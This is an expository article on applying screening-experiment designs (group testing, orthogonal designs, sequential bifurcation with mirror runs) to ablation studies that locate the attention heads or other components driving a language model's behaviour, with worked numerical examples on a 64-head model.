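# Screening many candidate causes of model behaviour with few ablations

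## Ablations as a screening experiment

A screening experiment is a planned series of measurements for finding the few causes, among many candidates, that matter for some outcome. Engineers and chemists use screening when a process has more adjustable settings than they can study closely. *Screening Strategies in the Presence of Interactions* (Draguljić, Dean and colleagues) cites an experiment that used 18 measurements to screen 31 factors that might have influenced the yield of a chemical reaction. A screen produces a shortlist of factors to study in a second, more careful experiment. A false alarm therefore adds a little work to the second experiment, while a cause that the screen misses gets no further study. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) gives this as the reason practitioners often care more about finding the active factors than about ruling out the inactive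 ones.

Researchers who want to know why an AI model behaves as it does face much longer lists of candidate causes. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The model computes the logits through many layers of small parts. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to later ones, and neurons transform the information at a single position. Some of these parts produce the answer "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in", and many others have little to do with it. The direct way to tell them apart is to switch parts off, which is called ablation, and see how the answer changes.

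### What an ablation does

An ablation overwrites a head's output with another value, because the later layers of a trained network still need an input from it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the options for that value. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, which they consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Activation patching, also known as resample ablation, uses the head's output on a different prompt. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", swapping in the output from "The Louvre is in" changes the information about the landmark but preserves what the prompts share, such as the English language. Using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead finds the parts that track the prompt's language.

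So a statement like "this head matters" always implies a comparison. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. Zero ablation deletes both, and it can push the later layers far outside their usual range. It is still useful when no matched second prompt exists, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that grade answers), recommends it for that case. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) warn in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that overwriting a part systematically shifts the network's internal values, so the experiment measures the response to that shift rather than the effect of removing the part.

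Candidates can also lie outside the network, such as a sentence of the prompt or a group of training examples. To ablate them, the researcher leaves out the sentence or retrains the model without the examples. These ablations are easier to describe than those inside the network, but they don't always take less compute.

### The score, and the price of testing one at a time

The experiment also needs a numerical measure of the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, here logit("Rome") − logit("Paris"). This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a fall of 1 divides the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" by about 2.7. Other researchers use the probability of the right token, or its logarithm, and the choice can alter the findings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports results for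 the same kind of patch in GPT-2 XL using both probability and logit difference. The last token of the sentence's subject accounted for more of the effect when measured by probability. A weakness of logit difference is that it depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks.

Once a score is chosen, the obvious procedure is to measure the intact model once, then measure it again for each candidate with only that candidate switched off. Each measurement takes at least one forward pass, a complete calculation from text to logits. This is sensible for a few dozen heads and a single prompt, but the number of measurements grows fast as the parts get smaller. Shah and colleagues divided image classifiers into 2,306, 22,720 and 82,944 components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each position in the text as a separate node. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, they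 count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand forward passes a second, one sweep would take about a month for that prompt alone. One of their test sets had 120 pairs of prompts, and a full sweep over such a set would take 120 times as long.

Kramár and colleagues use gradients to avoid most of this computation. They start from attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all nodes from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The estimate is a linear approximation, and they document two ways in which it misses important nodes. A screening design needs only scores, not gradients, and it also suits cases where each run takes a lot of compute, such as training a model from scratch.

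### The additive model

The vocabulary of experimental design carries over to models almost word for word.

| Term | Meaning for an AI model |
|---|---|
| candidate, or factor | an attention head, a sentence of the prompt, a group of training examples |
| level | the state of one candidate: intact or ablated |
| mask | the list of levels of all candidates |
| run | one measurement of the behaviour under one mask |
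| response | the score from that run, such as a logit difference |
| design | the whole set of masks |

Suppose there are *p* candidates. Write $x_{ij} = 1$ if run *i* ablates candidate *j*, and $x_{ij} = 0$ if it leaves the candidate intact. The additive model of the response is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip} + \varepsilon_i .$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ is the score of the intact model. Each $\beta_j$ is the change in score from ablating candidate *j*, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Shah and colleagues fit a model of this form to neural networks, but code intact as 1 and ablated as 0. Statisticians more often code the two levels as +1 and −1, which makes each coefficient half the effect.

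An interaction between candidates *j* and *k* adds to the model a term $\beta_{jk} x_{ij} x_{ik}$, which is zero unless the run ablates both. The coefficient $\beta_{jk}$ is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* (Rocke, 2026) gives a small industrial example with three factors, T (temperature), C and K. Raising the temperature adds 12 to the response when C and K are both low. It adds 14 when only C is high, so the interaction of T and C is 2. It adds 31 when only K is high, so the interaction of T and K is 19.

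The main effect of temperature is the average change it produces over all states of the other factors, which is 23 for Rocke's figures. Changing the temperature alone, from the base state, would have given 12. One-at-a-time testing measures only the effect from the base state, which equals the main effect only if there are no interactions or the interactions happen to average out.

Suppose, for example, that either of two redundant heads is enough to keep the answer right, and that ablating both lowers performance by 5 points. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, yet each has a main effect of −2.5 points.

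Some interactions come from the measurement scale rather than the network. Suppose a model puts all its probability on two answers, with a logit difference of 6 in favour of the right one, and two heads each contribute 3. The effects add exactly on the logit scale. But the probability of the right answer falls from 0.998 to 0.953 when one head is off and to 0.5 when both are, so the joint loss is more than five times the sum of the separate losses.

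With 64 candidates there are 2,016 possible pairs, so a model with an intercept, every main effect and every pairwise interaction has 2,081 coefficients. Estimating them all would take at least as many runs, which few experimenters can do, and many screens therefore begin by leaving out the interactions.

### Where the noise comes from

The size of σ depends on what the experimenter repeats. With one fixed prompt and fixed weights there is practically no noise, because the same mask gives the same logits apart from rounding on parallel hardware. Woods and Lewis discuss this case for computer simulations. No large reading can arise by chance, so the experimenter can rank the effects by size without a significance test. Any errors come from interactions that the statistical model leaves out or from a design that mixes effects together.

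Usually the question is about a kind of prompt rather than a single prompt, so the score of a run is an average over a sample, and a different sample would have given a different average. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve small logic problems, uses 60 samples in most of its experiments and repeats some of the experiments to check significance. If the scores on single prompts have a standard deviation of 4, the average over 60 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Using the same prompts in every run removes part of this noise from the comparisons, but the result may then hold only for those prompts.

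Retraining adds another source of variation. A network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are set randomly, so two models trained on identical data still differ a little. An experimenter can average over several random seeds, but each extra seed requires another full training run.

### Why change many candidates at once

To illustrate these formulas, suppose a model has 64 attention heads and scores 10 when intact. Ablating head 12 lowers the score by 4, head 13 by 3 and head 50 by 2. The other 61 heads have no effect, there are no interactions, and the noise in each run has standard deviation 0.5.

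One-at-a-time testing takes 65 runs, one with everything intact and one for each head. The estimate for a head is the difference between two runs, so its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Here that is 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.71. Head 50 usually stands out, but in about one in fifteen sweeps, some head with no effect will show a bigger drop. All 64 estimates share the same intact run, so if that reading is too high, every head looks more important than it is.

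The alternative is to switch off several heads in each run and let every run count towards every head. Four runs are enough to show how this works for the three active heads, with the noise set aside for the moment:

| Run | Head 12 | Head 13 | Head 50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intact | intact | intact | 10 |
| 2 | intact | ablated | ablated | 5 |
| 3 | ablated | intact | ablated | 4 |
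| 4 | ablated | ablated | intact | 3 |

The average is 3.5 for runs 3 and 4, with head 12 off, and 7.5 for runs 1 and 2, with head 12 on. The difference, −4, is the correct effect of ablating head 12. Each pair has one run with head 13 off and one with head 50 off, so the effects of those heads cancel in the comparison. The same calculation gives −3 for head 13 and −2 for head 50. A design with this property is balanced (each candidate is off in half the runs) and orthogonal (for any two candidates, all four combinations of levels occur equally often).

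With *n* such runs, the estimate of an effect is the difference between two averages of *n*/2 runs each. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With four runs, the variance of each estimate is σ², half the variance from one-at-a-time testing with the same number of runs. The advantage grows with the number of factors. Woods and Lewis describe a family of orthogonal designs, due to Plackett and Burman, that handle up to *n* − 1 factors in *n* runs, where *n* is a multiple of four. The smallest such design for 64 heads has 68 runs, three more than one-at-a-time testing, and reduces the standard deviation of each estimate from 0.71 to 0.12. To match that precision by testing heads one at a time, the experimenter would have to do each of the 65 runs 34 times, for a total of 2,210 runs.

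Medical researchers use the same arithmetic. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST)* is the protocol for a trial of five components of a support programme for people with HIV. The trial was planned as one combined experiment with 512 participants, whereas five separate experiments would have needed 2,560.

The design gains precision by averaging out noise, but a model run deterministically on a single prompt has hardly any noise, so the gain there is small. A balanced design also ablates half the candidates in every run, which may disrupt a real network too much for the results to be useful, so the share to ablate should be planned rather than fixed at half.

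### What has to hold for fewer runs

Changing many heads at once has made the answers sharper, but it has not made the experiment smaller. The additive model for 64 heads has 65 unknown coefficients, and no design can estimate all of them separately from fewer than 65 runs. A fixed design that stays below that number is supersaturated, in the usage of Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*. To get by with 20 runs, or 10, the experimenter has to assume something about the effects before seeing them. The methods for doing so lean, in different mixtures, on four assumptions:

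- Effect sparsity: only a few of the candidates are active, meaning that their effects are large enough to matter for the question asked.
- Additivity: ablating a set of candidates changes the score by the sum of their separate effects.
- Known signs: the experimenter knows in advance in which direction each active candidate moves the score, so that no two of them can cancel inside a group.
- Strong heredity: two candidates interact only if each of them also has a sizeable main effect.

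The 64-head case meets all four because its numbers were chosen that way, but real systems may not. Draguljić and colleagues say that engineers and chemists can often state the direction of an effect beforehand. They also report that strong heredity fails quite frequently in practice, so they prefer to look for interactions from the first stage of a screen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an additive model is clearly the wrong form for a modern network, whose parts interact in highly non-linear ways, but they found that a fitted additive model could still predict the outcome of ablations that weren't used to fit it.

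## Testing candidates in groups, in two stages

The oldest way to screen with fewer tests than candidates comes from medicine. During the Second World War, the United States tested every man called up for military service for syphilis, using one laboratory analysis per man. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing blood samples from several men, say five, and analysing the mixture. The test reacts even to very diluted samples, so a negative result clears all five men. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately, using blood left over from the first draw.

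The same procedure works for ablations. The experimenter divides the candidates into groups and ablates each group as a unit. If the score doesn't change, the experimenter drops the whole group, and otherwise ablates its members one at a time.

### What it costs

Let *k* be the number of candidates, *g* the size of a group and *p* the probability that any one candidate is active, independently of the others. (The additive model used *p* for the number of candidates, but writers on group testing use it for this probability.) The first stage takes *k*/*g* tests. A group contains no active candidate with probability $(1-p)^g$, and every other group needs *g* more tests. The expected total is

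$$E = \frac{k}{g} + k\left(1-(1-p)^g\right).$$

Larger groups make the first term smaller and the second larger. When *p* is small, $1-(1-p)^g$ is close to *gp*, so the cost per candidate is about 1/*g* + *gp*. This is lowest when *g* = 1/√*p*, where it equals 2√*p*. If 1% of the candidates are active, the rule gives groups of 10 and 0.2 tests per candidate. The exact formula prefers groups of 11, but the difference is negligible. Dorfman calculated the best size for a range of rates:

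| Share active | Best group size | Tests per 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 20 |
| 2% | 8 | 27 |
| 5% | 5 | 43 |
| 10% | 4 | 59 |
| 20% | 3 | 82 |
| 30% | 3 | 99 |

A bad guess about *p* adds only a moderate number of tests. If an experimenter expects 1% and uses groups of 11, but the true share is 5%, screening takes 52 tests per 100 candidates instead of the 43 it would take with a correct guess.

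The savings disappear when about 31% of candidates are active. Another procedure still saves tests at slightly higher rates. It tests two candidates together and, if the pair is active, tests one of them. If that one is inactive, the other must be active and doesn't need its own test. With *q* = 1 − *p*, the expected number of tests for the pair is 3 − *q* − *q*², which is below 2 when *p* is below about 0.38. Ungar proved in 1960 that above this value, no scheme of error-free group tests needs fewer tests on average than testing every candidate individually.

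Finding the active candidates also takes a minimum number of tests, even when they are rare. The results of *t* yes/no tests can distinguish at most $2^t$ possibilities, so the number of tests must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible active sets. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose 5 active candidates from 1,000, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 42.9, so any method that always finds the right five needs at least 43 yes/no tests in the worst case. Dorfman's procedure, with groups of 15, takes about 139. Splitting the active groups repeatedly, instead of testing all their members, brings the number much closer to the minimum. This limit applies to yes/no answers, but an ablation returns a number, which can carry more information if the noise is low.

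These calculations all assume that tests never err. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) gives the practical reason that people often consider a test for screening only if it rarely misclassifies, but a noisy ablation score doesn't meet that standard.

### From blood samples to factors

G. S. Watson applied the idea to factorial experiments in 1961. Morris quotes Watson's assumptions in *An Overview of Group Factor Screening*. All factors are equally likely to be active, independently of each other, and all active factors have the same positive effect. There are no interactions, the experimenter knows the direction of every possible effect, the errors are normal with a known constant variance, and the groups are of equal size. Watson also assumed that designs of the required sizes exist. He thought the assumptions were less limiting than they appeared, and Morris agrees that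 the method often works well when some of them fail.

For a neural network, the assumption about directions is the most worrying. Blood samples satisfy it because they can't contain a negative amount of antigen, so one man's blood can't hide another's infection. Dorfman relied on the same fact when he extended his method from yes/no tests to measurements. If a laboratory pools *n* batches of a chemical, the impurity of the pool is the average of the impurities of the batches. Retesting every pool that exceeds 1/*n* of the permitted impurity is therefore guaranteed to catch every bad batch, but the guarantee would fail if some batches could have negative impurity.

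Small effects can also add up so that a group seems to contain an important head when it doesn't. Eight heads that each lower the score by a trivial 0.2 will together lower it by 1.6, which could be mistaken for the effect of one important head. Draguljić and colleagues consider this the less serious error because the second stage can correct it.

### Eight groups of eight

The 64-head model from earlier scores 10 when intact, and ablating head 12, 13 or 50 lowers the score by 4, 3 or 2 respectively. The experimenter first divides the heads into eight groups, with heads 1 to 8 in the first, 9 to 16 in the second, and so on. Ignoring noise, ablating the second group gives a score of 3 and ablating the seventh gives 8, while ablating any of the other six leaves the score at 10. The experimenter then ablates the 16 heads in the second and seventh groups one at a time. This takes 1 + 8 + 16 =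 25 runs, including the intact baseline, compared with 65 for testing every head individually.

Part of this saving is luck, because heads 12 and 13 are in the same group. If the three active heads were in three different groups, the total would be 33.

With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each run, the estimated effect of a group has a standard deviation of 0.71. Suppose the experimenter keeps a group if ablating it lowers the score by more than 1. The screen then misses the seventh group, and head 50 with it, about 8% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduces this to under 2%, but inert groups that pass the screen then add about 11 runs to the second stage on average, up from about 4. Woods and Lewis note that experimenters commonly accept more false alarms at the first stage because dropping a group there also drops all its members.

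The total number of runs is therefore hard to predict. Mauro and Burns (1984), in *A Comparison of Random Balance and Two-Stage Group Screening Designs*, simulated a screen of 100 factors that was meant to take 62 runs on average. In 10% of the simulations, it took 84 or more. They suggest fixing the number of groups to carry forward to the second stage and choosing those with the largest estimated effects. In their preliminary trials, this worked about as well as the usual method.

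They also found that two-stage screening hardly works below a certain budget. With an average of 20 runs for 100 factors, even their best plan had only a 25% chance of finding the largest effect, which was more than nine times the standard deviation of the noise. Groups smaller than seven would use up the budget in the first stage, and following up even one larger group would exceed it. To keep the average at 20, they therefore had to ignore nearly every group.

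### When effects cancel

Now suppose that ablating head 51 raises the score by 2. Heads 50 and 51 are both in the seventh group, so ablating that group changes the score by −2 + 2 = 0, and the experimenter drops it, losing both heads. The screen now takes 17 runs instead of 25, which looks more efficient, but the saving comes from missing both heads. Morris reports the same pattern from a numerical study by Mauro and Smith, in which an even split between positive and negative effects gave both the fewest second-stage runs and the fewest correct detections.

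Some heads in language models have opposite effects. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the output, and "negative name mover" heads that lower the logit of "Mary". One layer has both kinds, so grouping heads by layer puts them together. McDougall and colleagues later attributed most of one negative head's behaviour to copy suppression, which means that the head lowers the logit of a word that appears in the text if earlier layers already favour that word.

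The number of active candidates missed because of cancellation depends on the size of the groups and how many candidates are active. Mauro (1983), in *A Comparison of Random Balance and Two-Stage Group Screening Designs*, calculated the losses for effects of equal size, four times the standard deviation of the noise. With 60 factors in groups of about seven, 16 of them active, the screen finds 87.5% of the active factors if all the effects have the same sign, and 49.6% if half are positive and half negative. With 240 factors in groups of three, again with 16 active, the figures are 100% and 94.1%. An experimenter who doesn't know the signs can therefore reduce the losses considerably by using smaller groups. In the example with 64 heads, if the grouping is random, the probability that two given heads are in the same group is 1/9 for groups of eight and 1/21 for groups of four.

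### Grouping by sign, regrouping and overlapping groups

If the experimenter can predict the direction of each effect, the simplest way to keep effects from cancelling is to put candidates with opposite signs in separate groups. Mauro and Burns report Kleijnen's suggestion that a few candidates whose direction is uncertain can each be tested alone.

When the signs of the effects are unknown, a preliminary experiment can estimate them. *A Two-Phase Screening Procedure for Simulation Experiments* (Sanchez, Wan and Lucas, 2005) tests this with a method that starts from one group and splits it repeatedly. The simulated systems had between 7 and 511 factors. In the hardest case, effects were spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the method alone found no important factor in any trial. It usually stopped after about 11 runs because it classified every factor in the first group as unimportant. When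 the factors were first sorted by estimated sign, it found at least 99.8% of the largest effects.

But the sorting took one run more than the number of factors. That was a small part of the total in their experiments, which used more than 17,000 runs for 511 factors and repeated runs many times to control the noise. For a model with little noise, the sorting would remove the advantage of group testing, because the same number of runs is enough to ablate every candidate individually. Where gradients are available, they could give approximate signs with much less computation.

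Another remedy is to repeat the first stage with new random groups, because two opposed heads that share a group the first time will probably be in different groups the second time. Keeping every head that was in an active group at least once protects against cancellation but makes the second stage larger. The experimenter could make the second stage smaller by keeping only heads that were in active groups both times, but then a single cancellation is enough to lose a head.

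Woods and Lewis describe iterated fractional factorial design, which combines random regrouping with random reversals of the two levels, so that some members of a group are ablated while the others are intact. If heads 50 and 51 are in the same group and only head 51 is reversed, the experimenter compares a run with head 50 ablated and head 51 intact, which scores 8, with a run in the opposite state, which scores 12. The two effects now reinforce each other. However, reversing head 13 in the same way would make its effect partly cancel that of head 12, shrinking their joint effect from −7 to −1. The reversals therefore have to vary between rounds, and the method takes more runs than other kinds of group screening. Woods and Lewis say its proponents suggest it for thousands of variables in a few large groups, and that simulations show it can work if very few of the variables are active.

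Candidates can also belong to two groups at once. Morris gives an example with 48 factors, arranged in three groups of 16 and again in four groups of 12, so that each group of 16 shares four factors with each group of 12. The second stage tests only the factors whose two groups are both active.

The 64 heads fit naturally into a grid of eight rows and eight columns, filled row by row, so that the rows are the groups from before. Without head 51, two rows and three columns are active. They cross at six heads, so the screen takes 1 + 16 + 6 = 23 runs. With head 51 included, the seventh row sums to zero as before, but heads 50 and 51 are in different columns, and both columns show an effect. Only the second row is active, and it crosses the four active columns at heads 10, 11, 12 and 13. Heads 10 and 11 have no effect when tested. No tested head explains the effects in the other two columns,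 so effects must have cancelled within a row. Testing the rest of those two columns takes 14 more runs and finds heads 50 and 51, bringing the total to 35 runs.

### Varying the groups together

So far each first-stage run has ablated one group. Treating the groups as factors in an orthogonal design makes the estimates more precise, as it did for single heads. Eight groups fit into a Plackett–Burman design of 12 runs, which reduces the standard deviation of each group's estimated effect from 0.71 to 0.29. But a typical run in this design ablates about 32 heads rather than 8.

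Morris gives an example with 50 factors in seven groups. The first stage needs eight runs. The groups' true coefficients are 6, 0, −4, 0, 0, 3 and 1, and each estimate has a standard error of about 1.4. The groups at 6 and 3 are likely to stand out. The group at −4 will too, but only if the experimenter looks for changes in both directions, which is unnecessary under Watson's assumptions. The group at 1 is easy to miss, although it contains two active factors, with coefficients of 3 and −2. If all four groups go forward, the second stage has 29 factors and takes 32 runs, for a total of 40. A single orthogonal design covering all 50 factors would take 52.

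An orthogonal design for the groups also lets the experimenter look for interactions early. *Detection of interactions in experiments on large numbers of factors* (Lewis and Dean, 2001) compares two strategies. Classical group screening estimates only the main effects of the groups at the first stage. Interaction group screening also estimates key interactions between groups, so it can keep two groups whose members matter mainly in combination. Lewis and Dean chose between the strategies and set the group sizes using the expected number of runs, the risk of exceeding a target number, and the share of active effects the screen would miss.

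Morris illustrates the second strategy with 20 factors in five groups of four. A 16-run design estimates the average score, five main effects and ten interactions between groups. Each interaction between two groups is the sum of 16 interactions between their members, and these can cancel too. A first stage of this kind cannot isolate an interaction between two members of the same group, because they are always ablated together. If the first group has a main effect and also interacts with the second, the follow-up model has 31 coefficients, compared with 211 for all 20 factors and their pairs. The first stage needs more runs as the number of groups grows. Eight groups have 28 pairs, so the example with 64 heads would need at least 37 runs before any follow-up.

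In 2014, Draguljić and colleagues used simulations to compare interaction group screening with one-stage designs that had fewer runs than effects. They screened 10, 15 or 20 factors, which gives a total of 55, 120 or 210 main effects and pairwise interactions. Each main effect was active with a probability between 0 and 0.2. An interaction was active with probability 0.25 if both of its factors had active main effects, 0.125 if one did and 0.005 if neither did. The active effects averaged 6, 12 or 24 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the inactive ones were small but not zero. Group screening always began with five groups and 16 runs. The one-stage designs had 32, 58 and 94 runs, chosen to be close to the median total for group screening. They simulated each setting 1,000 times and compared nine combinations of design and analysis.

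Most of the combinations did well when active and inactive effects differed greatly in size. When the effects were harder to tell apart, the most sensitive combination was group screening analysed with the Gauss–Dantzig selector, a regression method that favours models with few non-zero coefficients. It also declared fewer than 10% of the inactive effects active in every setting. All but one of the other combinations kept this rate below 25%. The exception was a Bayesian analysis of the one-stage design, which declared almost every effect active in some of the harder settings. The researchers think group screening did best because its first stage removed enough inert groups to make the second much easier.

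Two features of the simulations limit how far they apply to ablations. The simulations used 94 runs for 20 factors, whereas ablating each factor singly takes 21, so testing in groups saves runs only for an experimenter who also wants to find interactions. The simulations also assumed that the experimenter knew the direction of every main effect, so main effects could never cancel within a group. Every method was worse at finding interactions than at finding main effects, which Draguljić and colleagues attribute to the interactions' random signs.

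## Splitting groups step by step

Two-stage screening tests every member of an active group, even if only one of them matters. It usually takes less work to halve the group, test the halves, and keep halving until only single candidates are left. Bettonvil and Kleijnen (1997) used this idea to build sequential bifurcation, a screening method for simulation models with hundreds of inputs.

### One new run per split

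The experimenter puts the candidates in a fixed order and numbers them from 1 to *k*. Let *y*(*j*) be the score with the first *j* candidates ablated and the others intact. Then *y*(0) is the score of the intact model, and *y*(*k*) is the score with everything ablated. The runs for *y*(*a* − 1) and *y*(*b*) differ only in candidates *a* to *b*, so if effects add up, the joint effect of that group is

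$$E(a,b) = y(b) - y(a-1).$$

The search begins with *y*(0) and *y*(*k*), and stops if they are equal. Otherwise the experimenter measures the score at a point in the middle. This one run gives the effects of both halves, because the scores at the two ends are already known. The experimenter drops any half with no effect, splits any half that has one, and continues until each remaining group is a single candidate.

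Here is the whole search for the 64-head model, assuming no noise. Ablating heads 12, 13 and 50 lowers the score by 4, 3 and 2 respectively.

| Run | Heads ablated | Score | Effects of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10 | |
| 2 | 1–64 | 1 | 1–64: −9 |
| 3 | 1–32 | 3 | 1–32: −7; 33–64: −2 |
| 4 | 1–16 | 3 | 1–16: −7; 17–32: 0 |
| 5 | 1–48 | 3 | 33–48: 0; 49–64: −2 |
| 6 | 1–8 | 10 | 1–8: 0; 9–16: −7 |
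| 7 | 1–56 | 1 | 49–56: −2; 57–64: 0 |
| 8 | 1–12 | 6 | 9–12: −4; 13–16: −3 |
| 9 | 1–52 | 1 | 49–52: −2; 53–56: 0 |
| 10 | 1–10 | 10 | 9–10: 0; 11–12: −4 |
| 11 | 1–11 | 10 | 11: 0; **12: −4** |
| 12 | 1–14 | 3 | 13–14: −3; 15–16: 0 |
| 13 | 1–13 | 3 | **13: −3**; 14: 0 |
| 14 | 1–50 | 1 | 49–50: −2; 51–52: 0 |
| 15 | 1–49 | 3 | 49: 0; **50: −2** |

Run 8, for example, ablates heads 1 to 12 and gives a score of 6. The score was 10 with heads 1 to 8 ablated, so heads 9 to 12 account for a drop of 4. It was 3 with heads 1 to 16 ablated, so heads 13 to 16 account for a further drop of 3.

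The search takes 15 runs, compared with 25 for eight groups of eight and 65 for one head at a time. The advantage is larger with more candidates. With 5 active candidates among 1,000, sequential bifurcation needs at most 44 runs, while Dorfman's procedure takes about 139 tests. The advantage shrinks as more candidates become active. With 8 active heads spread evenly over the 64, the search takes 33 runs, and with 16 it takes 49. Without noise, the total cannot exceed 65, because there are only 65 values of *y*(*j*) to measure.

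If all the effects have the same sign, no member of a group can have a larger effect than the whole group. After run 3, the experimenter knows that no head from 33 to 64 lowers the score by more than 2. A search that uses all its allowed runs before testing every head individually therefore still gives an upper limit for the effect of each remaining head.

### Choosing the order

The number of runs depends on where the active candidates are in the list. If the three active heads were numbers 62, 63 and 64, the search would take only 9 runs, because most splits would remove a whole half. If they were spread as widely as possible, it would take 17. An experimenter who has some idea of which heads matter can therefore save runs by putting them next to each other at one end of the list. A wrong guess adds few runs, since three active heads never take more than 17.

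In *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003) recommend listing the factors in increasing order of expected importance. They also keep similar factors together because they conjecture that if one is unimportant, the rest probably are too. Where neither rule determines the groups, they choose group sizes that are powers of two.

Sanchez and colleagues estimated each factor's sign in a preliminary experiment, and could also use those estimates to sort the factors by effect size. Their preliminary results suggest that sorting saves many runs without changing which factors the search finds. For a language model, gradient estimates could provide a rough order.

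### Three assumptions

Kleijnen and colleagues assume that the response is a low-order polynomial, with main effects and perhaps interactions between pairs of factors. They also assume that the experimenter knows the sign of every main effect, and that a factor without a main effect has no interactions, which is the strong heredity assumption from earlier.

A mistake about signs does more damage here than in two-stage screening, because the search starts with much larger groups. If ablating head 51 raised the score by 2, heads 33 to 64 would have a joint effect of zero, and the experimenter would drop half of all the heads after the third run. In the simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, the method still found about 99% of the largest effects when one effect in eight was negative, 88% when a quarter were, and about 66% when three eighths were. These figures somewhat overstate how well the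 method works, because the effects with the unexpected sign were the smallest.

The experimenter can partly check the assumptions using the scores. If the signs are right and the effects are additive, *y*(*j*) can only move in one direction as *j* increases. A score outside the range set by its two neighbours means that an assumption has failed or the run was noisy. This check would not have revealed heads 50 and 51, though, because the experimenter would never have measured *y*(*j*) for any *j* between 32 and 64.

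Heredity fails if two heads matter only in combination. Suppose that ablating either head 20 or head 21 alone lowers the score by 3, but ablating both leaves it unchanged. Each head's main effect is zero, because ablating it lowers the score by 3 when the other is intact and raises it by 3 when the other is ablated. In the search above, both are in the group of heads 17 to 32, which still shows no effect after run 4, so the search drops the group and misses both heads. If a factor is suspected of behaving this way, Kleijnen and colleagues advise investigating it after the screen.

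### Mirror-image runs

Interactions distort the results even when heredity holds. The search measures each head's effect with all the earlier heads ablated and all the later ones intact. In the example from the first section, either of two redundant heads is enough to keep the answer right, and ablating both lowers the score by 5. If these are heads 12 and 13 and no other heads are active, then *y*(11) and *y*(12) are both 10, and *y*(13) is 5. The search attributes the whole loss to head 13 and discards head 12, although the two are equally important. If the order were reversed, it would discard head 13 instead.

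To correct this, the experimenter also measures the mirror image of each run, which switches every head to its opposite state. Let *y*₋(*j*) be the score with the first *j* heads intact and all the others ablated. The effect of heads *a* to *b* becomes

$$E(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[y(b) - y_-(b)\big] - \big[y(a-1) - y_-(a-1)\big]\Big).$$

If the two levels are coded as +1 and −1, an interaction between two heads contributes a multiple of the product of their codes. The mirror run reverses both codes but leaves their product unchanged, so the interaction cancels in *y*(*b*) − *y*₋(*b*). Main effects change sign in the mirror run, so they remain in the difference. Interactions among three heads also change sign, so the correction does not remove them.

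For the redundant heads, *y*₋(11) is 5, because both heads are off, while *y*₋(12) and *y*₋(13) are 10. Head 12 now has an effect of ½([10 − 10] − [10 − 5]) = −2.5, and head 13 has an effect of ½([5 − 10] − [10 − 10]) = −2.5. These are their true main effects, and the search finds both heads.

Adding mirror runs would increase the search in the table from 15 runs to 28, rather than 30, because the first two runs already mirror each other. The extra runs show whether interactions matter, but not which heads interact. If the ordinary runs alone give the same effects as the full set, interactions are probably unimportant.

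### Deciding when the runs are noisy

With the same noise as in two-stage screening and a cut-off of 1, each test of a group whose only active member is head 50 again has an 8% chance of missing it. Head 50 now has to pass six such tests after the first comparison. These tests share some runs, so their risks overlap, but the whole search still misses head 50 about 31% of the time. Doing every run four times reduces this to just over 1%, but takes about 60 runs in total, almost as many as testing each head once.

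The large groups at the start often have large effects that are easy to see, so repeating all runs equally often would be wasteful. *Controlled Sequential Bifurcation* (Wan, Ankenman and Nelson, 2003) uses the data to set the number of repeats. The experimenter chooses a lower threshold, Δ₀, which is the largest effect that still counts as unimportant, and an upper threshold, Δ₁, which is an effect they would not want to miss.

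Each test starts with a few runs of the two masks it compares. If the average difference is clearly high or clearly low given the observed noise, the experimenter classifies the group straight away. Otherwise, the experimenter does more runs before deciding. The number of runs needed is proportional to the estimated variance divided by (Δ₁ − Δ₀)², so halving the gap between the thresholds quadruples the number of runs.

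Wan and colleagues prove two guarantees for an additive model with normal noise. A factor whose effect is at most Δ₀ has at most a chosen probability α, such as 5%, of reaching the shortlist. A group whose total effect is at least Δ₁ has at least a chosen probability γ, such as 95%, of passing each test. The first guarantee covers the whole search, because a factor can only reach the shortlist by passing a test on its own. The second covers only one test at a time. If only one of 64 candidates is active, it has to pass seven tests to reach the shortlist. With independent tests that each had exactly 95% power, it would pass them all only 70% of the time.

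The proof holds even when the noise differs between masks. This is useful for ablations because scores may vary more from prompt to prompt when much of the network is off. An earlier method by Cheng assumes equal noise. Wan and colleagues compared their method with Cheng's on ten factors whose effects were all Δ₀, with noise that increased with the size of the group's effect. When the noise was large, Cheng's method declared factors important up to half the time, while theirs did so at most 5% of the time. With equal noise, the two methods performed much more similarly.

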